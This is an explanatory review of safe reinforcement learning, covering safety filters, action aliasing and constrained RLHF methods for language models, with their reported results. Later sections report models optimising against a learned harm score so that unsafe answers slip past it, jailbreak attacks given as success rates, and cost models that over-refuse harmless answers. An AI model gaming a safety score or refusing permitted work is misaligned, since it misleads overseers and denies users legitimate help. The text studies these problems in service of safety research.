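UCP, a 2026 successor by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, penalises each run's excess over the budget instead of capping the average. On their car task, it achieved a somewhat higher return than a version trained for one budget. That version was also much more cautious, so the comparison doesn't show that flexibility about the budget improves return, but it gives no sign of a large loss.

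### A filter that costs nothing

Researchers disagree most about how much safety filters reduce reward, if at all. Oh and colleagues present a theorem against the common view that filters lower reward and hinder learning, which they regard as a misconception. On that view, a filter can, for example, leave an agent oscillating at the edge of the safe region.

They treat the filter φ as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action a, and the environment carries out φ(s, a). This gives a filtered MDP whose states are those in Ω*, the largest set in which the agent can stay safe for good, with

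P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Suppose the filter always returns a safe action and never changes one that is already safe. The agent then stays in Ω* throughout training. If a policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then running that policy with the filter in the original MDP gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's return.

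The proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the optimal value is

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). In the original problem, restricted to safe actions, it is

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

The filtered action φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), and the filter doesn't change actions that are already safe. Applying it to every action therefore gives exactly the set A_safe(s). The two maxima are over the same set of actions, so the two equations have the same solution.

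The theorem also states that an algorithm which converges on ordinary MDPs converges on the filtered one. Apart from technical conditions, it needs the following:

- Every episode starts in Ω*.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays fixed.
- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as enough exploration, also hold in the filtered MDP.

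Under the theorem, filtering loses no reward relative to the best safe policy, but that policy may earn far less than the best policy overall. If the courier's owner counts only the slow route as safe, an agent trained through the filter learns to earn 6. The fast route earns 10, and the difference of 4 is due to the safety requirement rather than the filter.

### The Safety-Gymnasium results

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In one, the car drives to a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. They compared CPO and ordinary SAC with agents that used their two learned filters.

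On the goal task, the agents with filters reached about the same return as SAC. CPO was far behind after 100,000 steps but caught up when trained for longer. On the circle task, the agent whose filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre learned faster than the others and finished with a higher return, even when CPO had extra training.

These results support the claim that filtering need not hinder learning. They provide little evidence about how much reward an agent gives up for safety, because the SAC agent's episode ended at its first violation. That agent lost all its future reward if it crashed, so it also had a strong reason to drive safely. An agent that could drive through the walls without consequence might have earned more.

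The speedup in learning also excludes the work of building the filter. Oh and colleagues trained the filter's safety policy for two million steps, at least 13 times the 100,000 to 150,000 steps in the main comparison. A filter can serve many tasks if the dynamics and the failure set stay the same, but for a single task it saves no training steps overall.

Few real filters are perfect. If a filter is sound but rejects some safe actions, the same proof works with the verified safe set in place of the full safe set. The agent can then learn the best policy within the verified set, but that policy may be much worse than the best safe policy.

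A filter can also fail to keep an agent safe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) builds filters on a Koopman model, which extends the state with functions of it so that nonlinear dynamics become approximately linear. In one task, a robot in a corridor has to turn before it can move away from a wall. The filter checks only one step ahead, so it cannot plan this manoeuvre. A SAC agent with the filter was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for an agent with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter.

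### Action aliasing

Even with a perfect filter, the neural network has to find the best safe policy, and projection can make this harder. In the example of the car approaching a wall, the filter turns coasting, braking at 1 and braking at 2 all into braking at 2.42, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. If braking at 3 would be best, an agent that proposes 1 gains nothing by proposing 1.1, so a learning method that makes small improvements gets no signal to move towards 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

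Its effect depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic (the network that estimates action values) learns the value of proposed actions. A perfect critic would give the same value to every braking level from 0 to 2.42, so its slope there would be zero.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns only the values of executed actions, and training calculates the gradient through the projection. With θ for the policy's weights and a_safe for the executed action, the chain rule gives

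dQ/dθ = dQ/da_safe · da_safe/da · da/dθ

For the car, a_safe is the larger of a and 2.42, so the middle factor is zero whenever a is below 2.42. When actions have several dimensions, the projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values. Training can still differ, because errors in the learned critic may leave a gradient component that helps the agent, and differentiating through the projection always removes that component. For some algorithms with randomised policies, including A2C, the two arrangements give identical updates.

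Their experiments on four simulated tasks fit this account. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, filtering in the environment worked clearly better than filtering in the policy on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, the two arrangements gave the same returns.

A common remedy is to charge the agent for each correction:

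r′ = r − w · ‖a − a_safe‖²

The penalty restores a gradient towards the safe set. If the filter is perfect, the penalty need not lower the best attainable return, because the best safe policy can propose only safe actions and never be penalized. But an agent that chooses actions at random near the border of the safe set will sometimes be penalized, so it may stay further from the border than necessary. In a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles, the remedies slightly lowered A2C's return.

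Similar remedies helped TD3 when the filter was in the policy. On every task, at least one of them matched or beat filtering in the environment with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Markgraf and colleagues compared the methods using the best of four penalty weights for each, so a designer who can't try several weights may do worse.

Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing, where the safety filter maps different actions to the same safe action, can stop an agent from learning even when the filter is treated as part of the environment. They trained SAC agents to balance a pole on a cart, and four of ten runs never learned the task. Those runs had returns between 8 and 32, while the others had returns of about 136. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's value estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole action range,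 compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four runs, which then earned returns of 134 to 137 without violations. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. These findings are consistent with Oh and colleagues' convergence result, which applies only to algorithms that would converge without the filter. The best safe policy still existed in the stalled runs, but the network received no signal that led to it.

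The filter view was meant to keep safety out of the reward, but this remedy puts a penalty back in. A poorly chosen penalty weight does less harm here than in the pure penalty view, because a sound filter still prevents violations and the agent only learns less well.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods of enforcing a verified safe set on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. All three used the same set of verified states. They ran each method with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm, for a total of 50 training runs per task.

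On the quadcopter, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did much worse when the agent learned from its proposed actions without a penalty, as one would expect from aliasing. Projection also makes the agent try actions on the border of the safe set far more often than actions inside it, while random replacement spreads trials over the whole set.

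Penalizing agents for each intervention gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and these agents earned more reward than the unfiltered agents did on average. Learning from executed actions instead of proposed ones helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy.

Masking avoids aliasing because the agent proposes only verified actions. But the box-shaped version for continuous actions may exclude actions that the other mechanisms allow. This version did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadcopter.

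Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting point in the middle of the safe region, so pursuing reward also keeps the agent safe. This makes the benchmark useful for testing how each mechanism affects learning, but poorly suited to measuring how much reward the agent gives up to stay safe. The ranking of the mechanisms could change when the best actions lie on the border, because projection keeps the agent there and random replacement moves it away.

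### Three separate losses

The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different losses. Let J_best be the highest return of any policy, J_safe the highest return of any safe policy, and J_ver the highest return within the verified set. If J_agent is the trained agent's return and the agent stays within that set, the total loss splits into three parts:

J_best − J_agent = (J_best − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_ver) + (J_ver − J_agent)

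The brackets contain the reward lost to the constraint itself, to an over-cautious safe set, and to imperfect learning. None of these losses can be negative. For the courier with a cap of 0.05 and 100 recorded trips per route, the constraint reduces reward by 10 − 7.78 = 2.22, and the over-cautious safe set reduces it by another 7.78 − 6.12 = 1.66. An agent that settles on the slow route loses a further 0.12 through imperfect learning.

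A filtered agent can still get more reward than an unfiltered one, as in some of the experiments above, because the unfiltered agent also learns imperfectly. If the filter prevents useless crashes, the filtered agent can gain more reward from better learning than it loses to the constraint.

Ablations by Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring the three losses separately. Their system is a point that accelerates along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, although the reward is highest at −2 and 2. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better:

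| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Their learned filter, FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, with a policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through a cruder filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through the cruder filter, loosely set | −187.46 | 0% |

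The last agent left the safe region in every run and earned 31.9 more reward than the best safe controller, so the safety constraint lowers the achievable reward by at least that much. Replacing the exact filter with the cruder one lowers reward by 22.0, while learning through the exact filter lowers it by only 0.03. In this small system, a good filter hardly hinders learning, as Oh and colleagues would predict, but the constraint still reduces reward substantially.

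However, the agent has to train with the filter in place. On a task where a car drives in a circle, FAITH's return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 when Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards.

The results of Kushwaha and Biron show how much the total price varies between tasks. These are averages over five SAC runs with and without their filter:

| Task | Return, no filter | Return, with filter | Change | Violations, no filter | Violations, with filter |
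|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 137 | 136 | −1% | 32% of episodes | None |
| Moving a balanced pole along a path | 141 | 136 | −4% | 58% of episodes | None |
| Circling inside a square | 58.4 | 35.3 | −40% | All episodes | None |
| Walker, with a speed limit | 4,347 | 2,540 | −42% | 88% of steps | 2.4% of steps |
| HalfCheetah, with a speed limit | 10,194 | 2,710 | −73% | 98% of steps | 0.0% of steps |

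On HalfCheetah, the agents with a penalty or a multiplier also earned about 2,700. Since three such different methods earned similar rewards, most of the loss probably comes from the speed limit itself.

On Walker, the filtered agent broke the speed limit on few steps, but at least once in 80% of episodes. Kushwaha and Biron then looked for a safer margin. They started at eight times the original margin and reduced it in steps, testing each one on 300 new episodes. A margin passed if at most eight of those episodes were unsafe. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that had passed, which on Walker was two or four times the original. Unsafe episodes fell to 0.1%, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318. Eight of the ten Walker and HalfCheetah policies trained with a penalty passed the same test without any filter, with an average return of 2,716. The wider margin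 therefore reduced the return far more than the speed limit required.

A filter can also appear to reduce reward less because it enforces fewer limits. On a quadcopter tracking task, the filtered agent earned a reward of 213 and the agent with a multiplier earned 204. But the filter enforced only a minimum altitude, and the filtered agent broke some other limit on 12.6% of steps, while the agent with a multiplier broke none. When Kushwaha and Biron added a multiplier for the remaining limits, the filtered agent also broke none and earned 204.

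### Measuring each loss

For a small system with known dynamics, an experimenter can calculate J_best, J_safe and J_ver by dynamic programming and compare them with the trained agent's return. For a larger one, the experimenter needs controlled comparisons:

- To estimate the loss from the constraint, train agents without a filter, a penalty or an early end to the episode, and compare their return with that of the best safe policy found by any method.
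- To estimate the loss from caution, train the same agent through the deployed filter and through one that uses the simulator's true dynamics.
- To estimate the loss from learning, keep the filter fixed and start some agents from a copy of a good safe controller. If they finish with a higher return than agents that start from scratch, the difference is a minimum for what the latter lost.

Kushwaha and Biron ran part of the second comparison by replacing the learned model in their filter with the benchmark's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Safety hardly changed in most cases. But they kept the same trained policies, so the test does not show how much more reward an agent could have earned by training with the better filter.

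Each comparison should include several levels of risk, so that a method doesn't appear better just because it takes more chances. Some tasks should reward actions close to the border of the safe set. Each comparison also needs enough runs to reveal occasional failures. If aliasing stalls one run in ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

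## Can harmful text be given a cost and a limit?

A simulator can count collisions or time steps spent over a speed limit, so two researchers who test the same policy will get much the same cost. But people have to judge the harm in a language model's answer, and they disagree. Several groups have nevertheless treated safe text generation as a constrained MDP, with a cost that a neural network learns from people's judgments.

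### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. A special token ends the text. The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. Adding one or more costs with limits turns the MDP into a CMDP.

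In text generation, the transition probabilities are known exactly, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. This makes one part of the problem easier than in a hospital or a chiller plant. However, the cost is unknown, and it is hard to assign one to a single token because the same opening words can lead to a warning or to a recipe for poison.

Most methods therefore treat the whole answer as one action. The prompt x is the state, the answer y is the action, and the episode ends after one step. This is the courier's problem with a vastly longer list of routes:

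maximise E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d

R measures helpfulness and C measures harm. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model may drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to combine this constraint with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict their preferences, and the network's score becomes the reward. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough reply is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so raters who can give only a single preference have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

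Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers separately whether each answer was safe under 14 categories of harm, which of two answers was more helpful, and which was more harmful. Separating the questions raised agreement between raters from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. The cost still comes from labels on which raters disagree about a third of the time.

The reward model learns a score R such that

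Pr(people prefer y to y′) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The cost model learns C in the same way from the harm comparisons. Comparisons alone only determine differences in cost, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the training loss. If y is the more harmful answer of a pair, the loss is

−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s · C(y)) − log σ(s′ · C(y′))

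where s and s′ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Training then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier with the usual primal-dual loop. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that it always stays positive.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo scores, which measure strength in pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80%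 of comparisons with the original model.

This is good evidence that training against a learned cost can reduce harm as people judge it. But the evaluation prompts were fairly similar to the training prompts. They covered the same 14 categories, and some came from the same searches for weaknesses.

### Averages, confidence bounds and tails

Dai and colleagues first required C ≤ 0 for every answer, then limited the average cost instead because the stricter constraint is hard to enforce. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that very safe answers can then offset unsafe ones, which they call safety compensation. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the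 starting model's average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

They instead penalise the average of max(0, C), so that very safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell during training. The problem seems to come more from the cost scale than from the CMDP. The learned cost is a log-odds score that can be far below zero, while the courier's cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On the courier's scale, the two answers above would average 0.5, and a limit of 0.05 would mean that at most 5% of answers are unsafe. Even then, the unsafe 5% could all be answers to the same kind of question.

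Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the cap on average cost and add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

average cost + K · standard deviation ≤ d

where K depends on the confidence required and the number of samples. A final check on held-out prompts, like the one for offline policies, rejects the model if the upper confidence bound on its average cost exceeds the limit. In 30 trials with a small model and 90% confidence, it never returned a model over the limit. Thirty trials are just enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the final check, so the trials did not show whether that check would catch a bad model.

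With a larger model, Chittepu and colleagues compared five limits in one run each. Ordinary Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would break this assumption.

RAD is a method for the view that rare bad outcomes should be limited. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole cost distribution of the new model with that of the reference model. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers stay within, they require

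∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

so the weighted reduction in cost must be at least κ. Putting all the weight w on the highest costs targets CVaR, and equal weights target the average. The formula counts only the parts of the distribution that improve, so it does not by itself stop other parts from getting worse. They report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

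With CVaR weights, the cost model rated 97% of RAD's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. With equal weights, RAD scored 92%, so the improvement came from the emphasis on the tail. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and lost more often on helpfulness, as usually happens when a method limits the tail.

### Prices that work better for text

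Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights favoured one objective at the expense of the other, and even the best two, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted multiplier in evaluations by GPT-4, a large language model. Similarly, no fixed penalty could single out the best mixture of routes in the courier example. But the KL term strengthens the theoretical case for penalties.

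Suppose the courier also has to stay close to a fair coin toss between the routes, with β = 1. Its best share of fast trips, q, then satisfies

q / (1 − q) = exp(4 − 0.09λ)

At λ = 46.9 this gives q = 0.444, the unique best share, and a failure rate of 0.05. Raising λ to 50 lowers the failure rate only to 0.044, whereas without the KL term it would drop to 0.01. A fixed weight can therefore select the constrained solution if the designer finds the right value. Failing to find it among seven widely spaced weights is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

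*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to avoid retraining the language model. Its method, LARA, samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for reward R and cost C, and searches for the multiplier λ at which the expected cost equals the limit. The search is simple because expected cost never rises as λ increases. To answer a new prompt, LARA generates N answers and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

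For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. The average cost was above the limit for smaller values and within it for larger ones, as the theory predicts. The theory covers choosing among complete answers. Using the same λ to choose each token is only a rule of thumb, because the scores of partial answers are approximations. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harm, but LARA lets a designer change the limit without retraining the model.

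Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to the exact penalty, with a fixed weight λ on any average cost above the limit. They prove that if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by no more than ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. If rewards can be negative, the argument needs a λ twice as large. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment, without reference to R_max. The theorem covers only the average cost of a perfectly optimised policy, and they acknowledge that it does not apply to individual answers.

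### Safe regions inside the network

A safe action set is harder to define for text. A model can usually stop or change course before it writes anything harmful, so a filter that checked only whether a harmless ending was still possible would allow almost every token until the text was about to become harmful. Chen, As and Krause instead look for a safe region among the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

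Their method, SaP, learns up to several dozen linear inequalities from texts labelled safe or unsafe. A text counts as safe if its activations h satisfy all of them, so the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the activations fall outside it before the next token, the method looks for the nearest h′ inside:

minimise ‖h − h′‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k

Here f is a learned transformation of the activations, and φₖ and ξₖ define side k of the polytope. The model then continues from h′. SaP uses the same projection idea that Dalal and colleagues used for physical actions, but solves the problem only approximately.

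They tested SaP against nine attacks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get a harmful answer from a model. The share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, the training data included examples of the three most effective attacks on each model, so the test was only partly new to them. Under many attacks, Ministral's answers also became incoherent, and these count as successful defences even though they are useless to the reader.

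Unlike a verified safe set, the learned region can also accept unsafe texts. The polytope classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly. An ordinary neural network was more accurate (97% against the polytope's 91% on Llama2-7B) but gave less protection when used for the same kind of steering. Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to how well a cost or constraint will work once a method changes the model's behaviour to satisfy it.

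### What a limit on the score guarantees

The best argument for a learned cost is that other people can inspect it. When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, the designer's view of how much harm a helpful answer may do is only implicit in thousands of preferences. A separate cost model has a stated limit, and anyone with access can run it on new answers and compare the results with human judgments.

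Pandit and colleagues did this for Safe RLHF's cost model and found serious faults. The model marked only 94 of 1,000 of Safe RLHF's own answers as safe. Their new model marked 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714 of those, so the older model must have rejected more than 600 harmless answers. For example, it marked an answer as unsafe that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's sensitivity to keywords and to the comparisons used to train it. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the loss still pushes up the predicted cost of one of them, and k answers provide k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels.

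The prompts came from their own collection, which favours the new model, but the older one also did badly on XSTest, an outside set containing both harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words. Dai and colleagues had found their cost models classified about 85% to 96% of answers correctly on data similar to their training data. The fault therefore seems to appear mostly on unfamiliar text, though a poorly placed threshold could have a similar effect.

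Sceptics can still object that the limit applies to estimated cost rather than actual harm. When Pandit and colleagues trained a model against their new cost, that cost model accepted 898 of 1,000 answers, but people judged 56 of those (6%) unsafe. HC-RLHF's confidence bound does not cover such errors, because its final check uses new prompts but the same cost model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes costs that omit a kind of harm from costs that include it but underestimate it. Scoring more samples with the same cost model would not correct either error.

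Optimisation can also make the errors more common. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system that generates N answers, discards those a learned filter rejects, and returns the accepted one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe, and these always have the highest reward because they give the user exactly what a harmful prompt asked for. The risk of returning an unsafe answer is then 1% with one accepted answer, 9.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which people accept fewer of a model's answers after training, even though the learned score had predicted their preferences well.

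The later methods look less impressive when someone other than a learned cost model judges them:

| Comparison | According to a learned cost model | According to another judge |
|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF has far fewer harmful answers | HC-RLHF less harmful in 46% of pairs, more harmful in 29% (GPT-4) |
| RAD with CVaR weights and Safe RLHF | 97% and 93% of answers safe | RAD less harmful in 29% of pairs, more harmful in 25% (GPT-4o-mini) |
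| Certifiable Safe RLHF and Safe RLHF | 106 and 22 of 120 answers to attacks safe | Certifiable Safe RLHF wins 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half (people) |
| LARA at λ = 0.6 and at λ = 0 | Much less harmful at 0.6 | Hardly any difference (GPT-4o-mini) |

The columns are not directly comparable, because most of the judges saw different prompts and two models that are both usually safe will often tie. The last row is the most troubling, because both judgments covered the same 1,024 prompts. LARA reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, and concludes that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating general quality. That is plausible, but the multiplier may also have lowered the score more than it lowered the harm. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

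A learned cost is still useful. Human raters saw a large improvement in Safe RLHF's model over the original, which training on a meaningless score could hardly have produced. The case for the guarantees is much weaker, because they are most precise about the learned cost, which matters less than the harm it is meant to measure.

### Testing the cost on unfamiliar prompts

RAD's comparison with GPT-4o-mini comes closest to the test needed. It used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that were not used to train the language model or the cost model. But it measured only which of two answers was less harmful, so it does not show how often either model gives a harmful answer.

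A better test would first freeze the language model, the cost model and the limit. The experimenter would then collect prompts unlike the training data, such as new kinds of attack, other languages and long conversations (Safe RLHF was designed for single exchanges). Labelers would judge random samples of answers from each range of the learned cost, without knowing an answer's score or which model wrote it. For technical instructions, the labelers should include specialists, because a crowdworker may not know whether a recipe for a dangerous substance would work.

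The most informative comparison is between answers the model gives to the same prompts before and after training, matched so that both sets have the same low cost. If the cost measures harm equally well in both sets, about the same share of each should be harmful. A higher share after training would suggest that the model has learned to write answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. Repeating the comparison with several multipliers and several values of N would show whether stronger optimisation makes the problem worse.

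Showing that fewer than 1% of low-cost answers are harmful takes about 300 randomly chosen answers with no harmful ones among them, so testing 14 categories separately takes about 4,200 labels. That is affordable and would reveal a dangerous category that an overall average hides. The test also needs harmless prompts with alarming words, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. People should also try to break the frozen system after seeing its answers, since real attackers will not draw their prompts from a fixed distribution.
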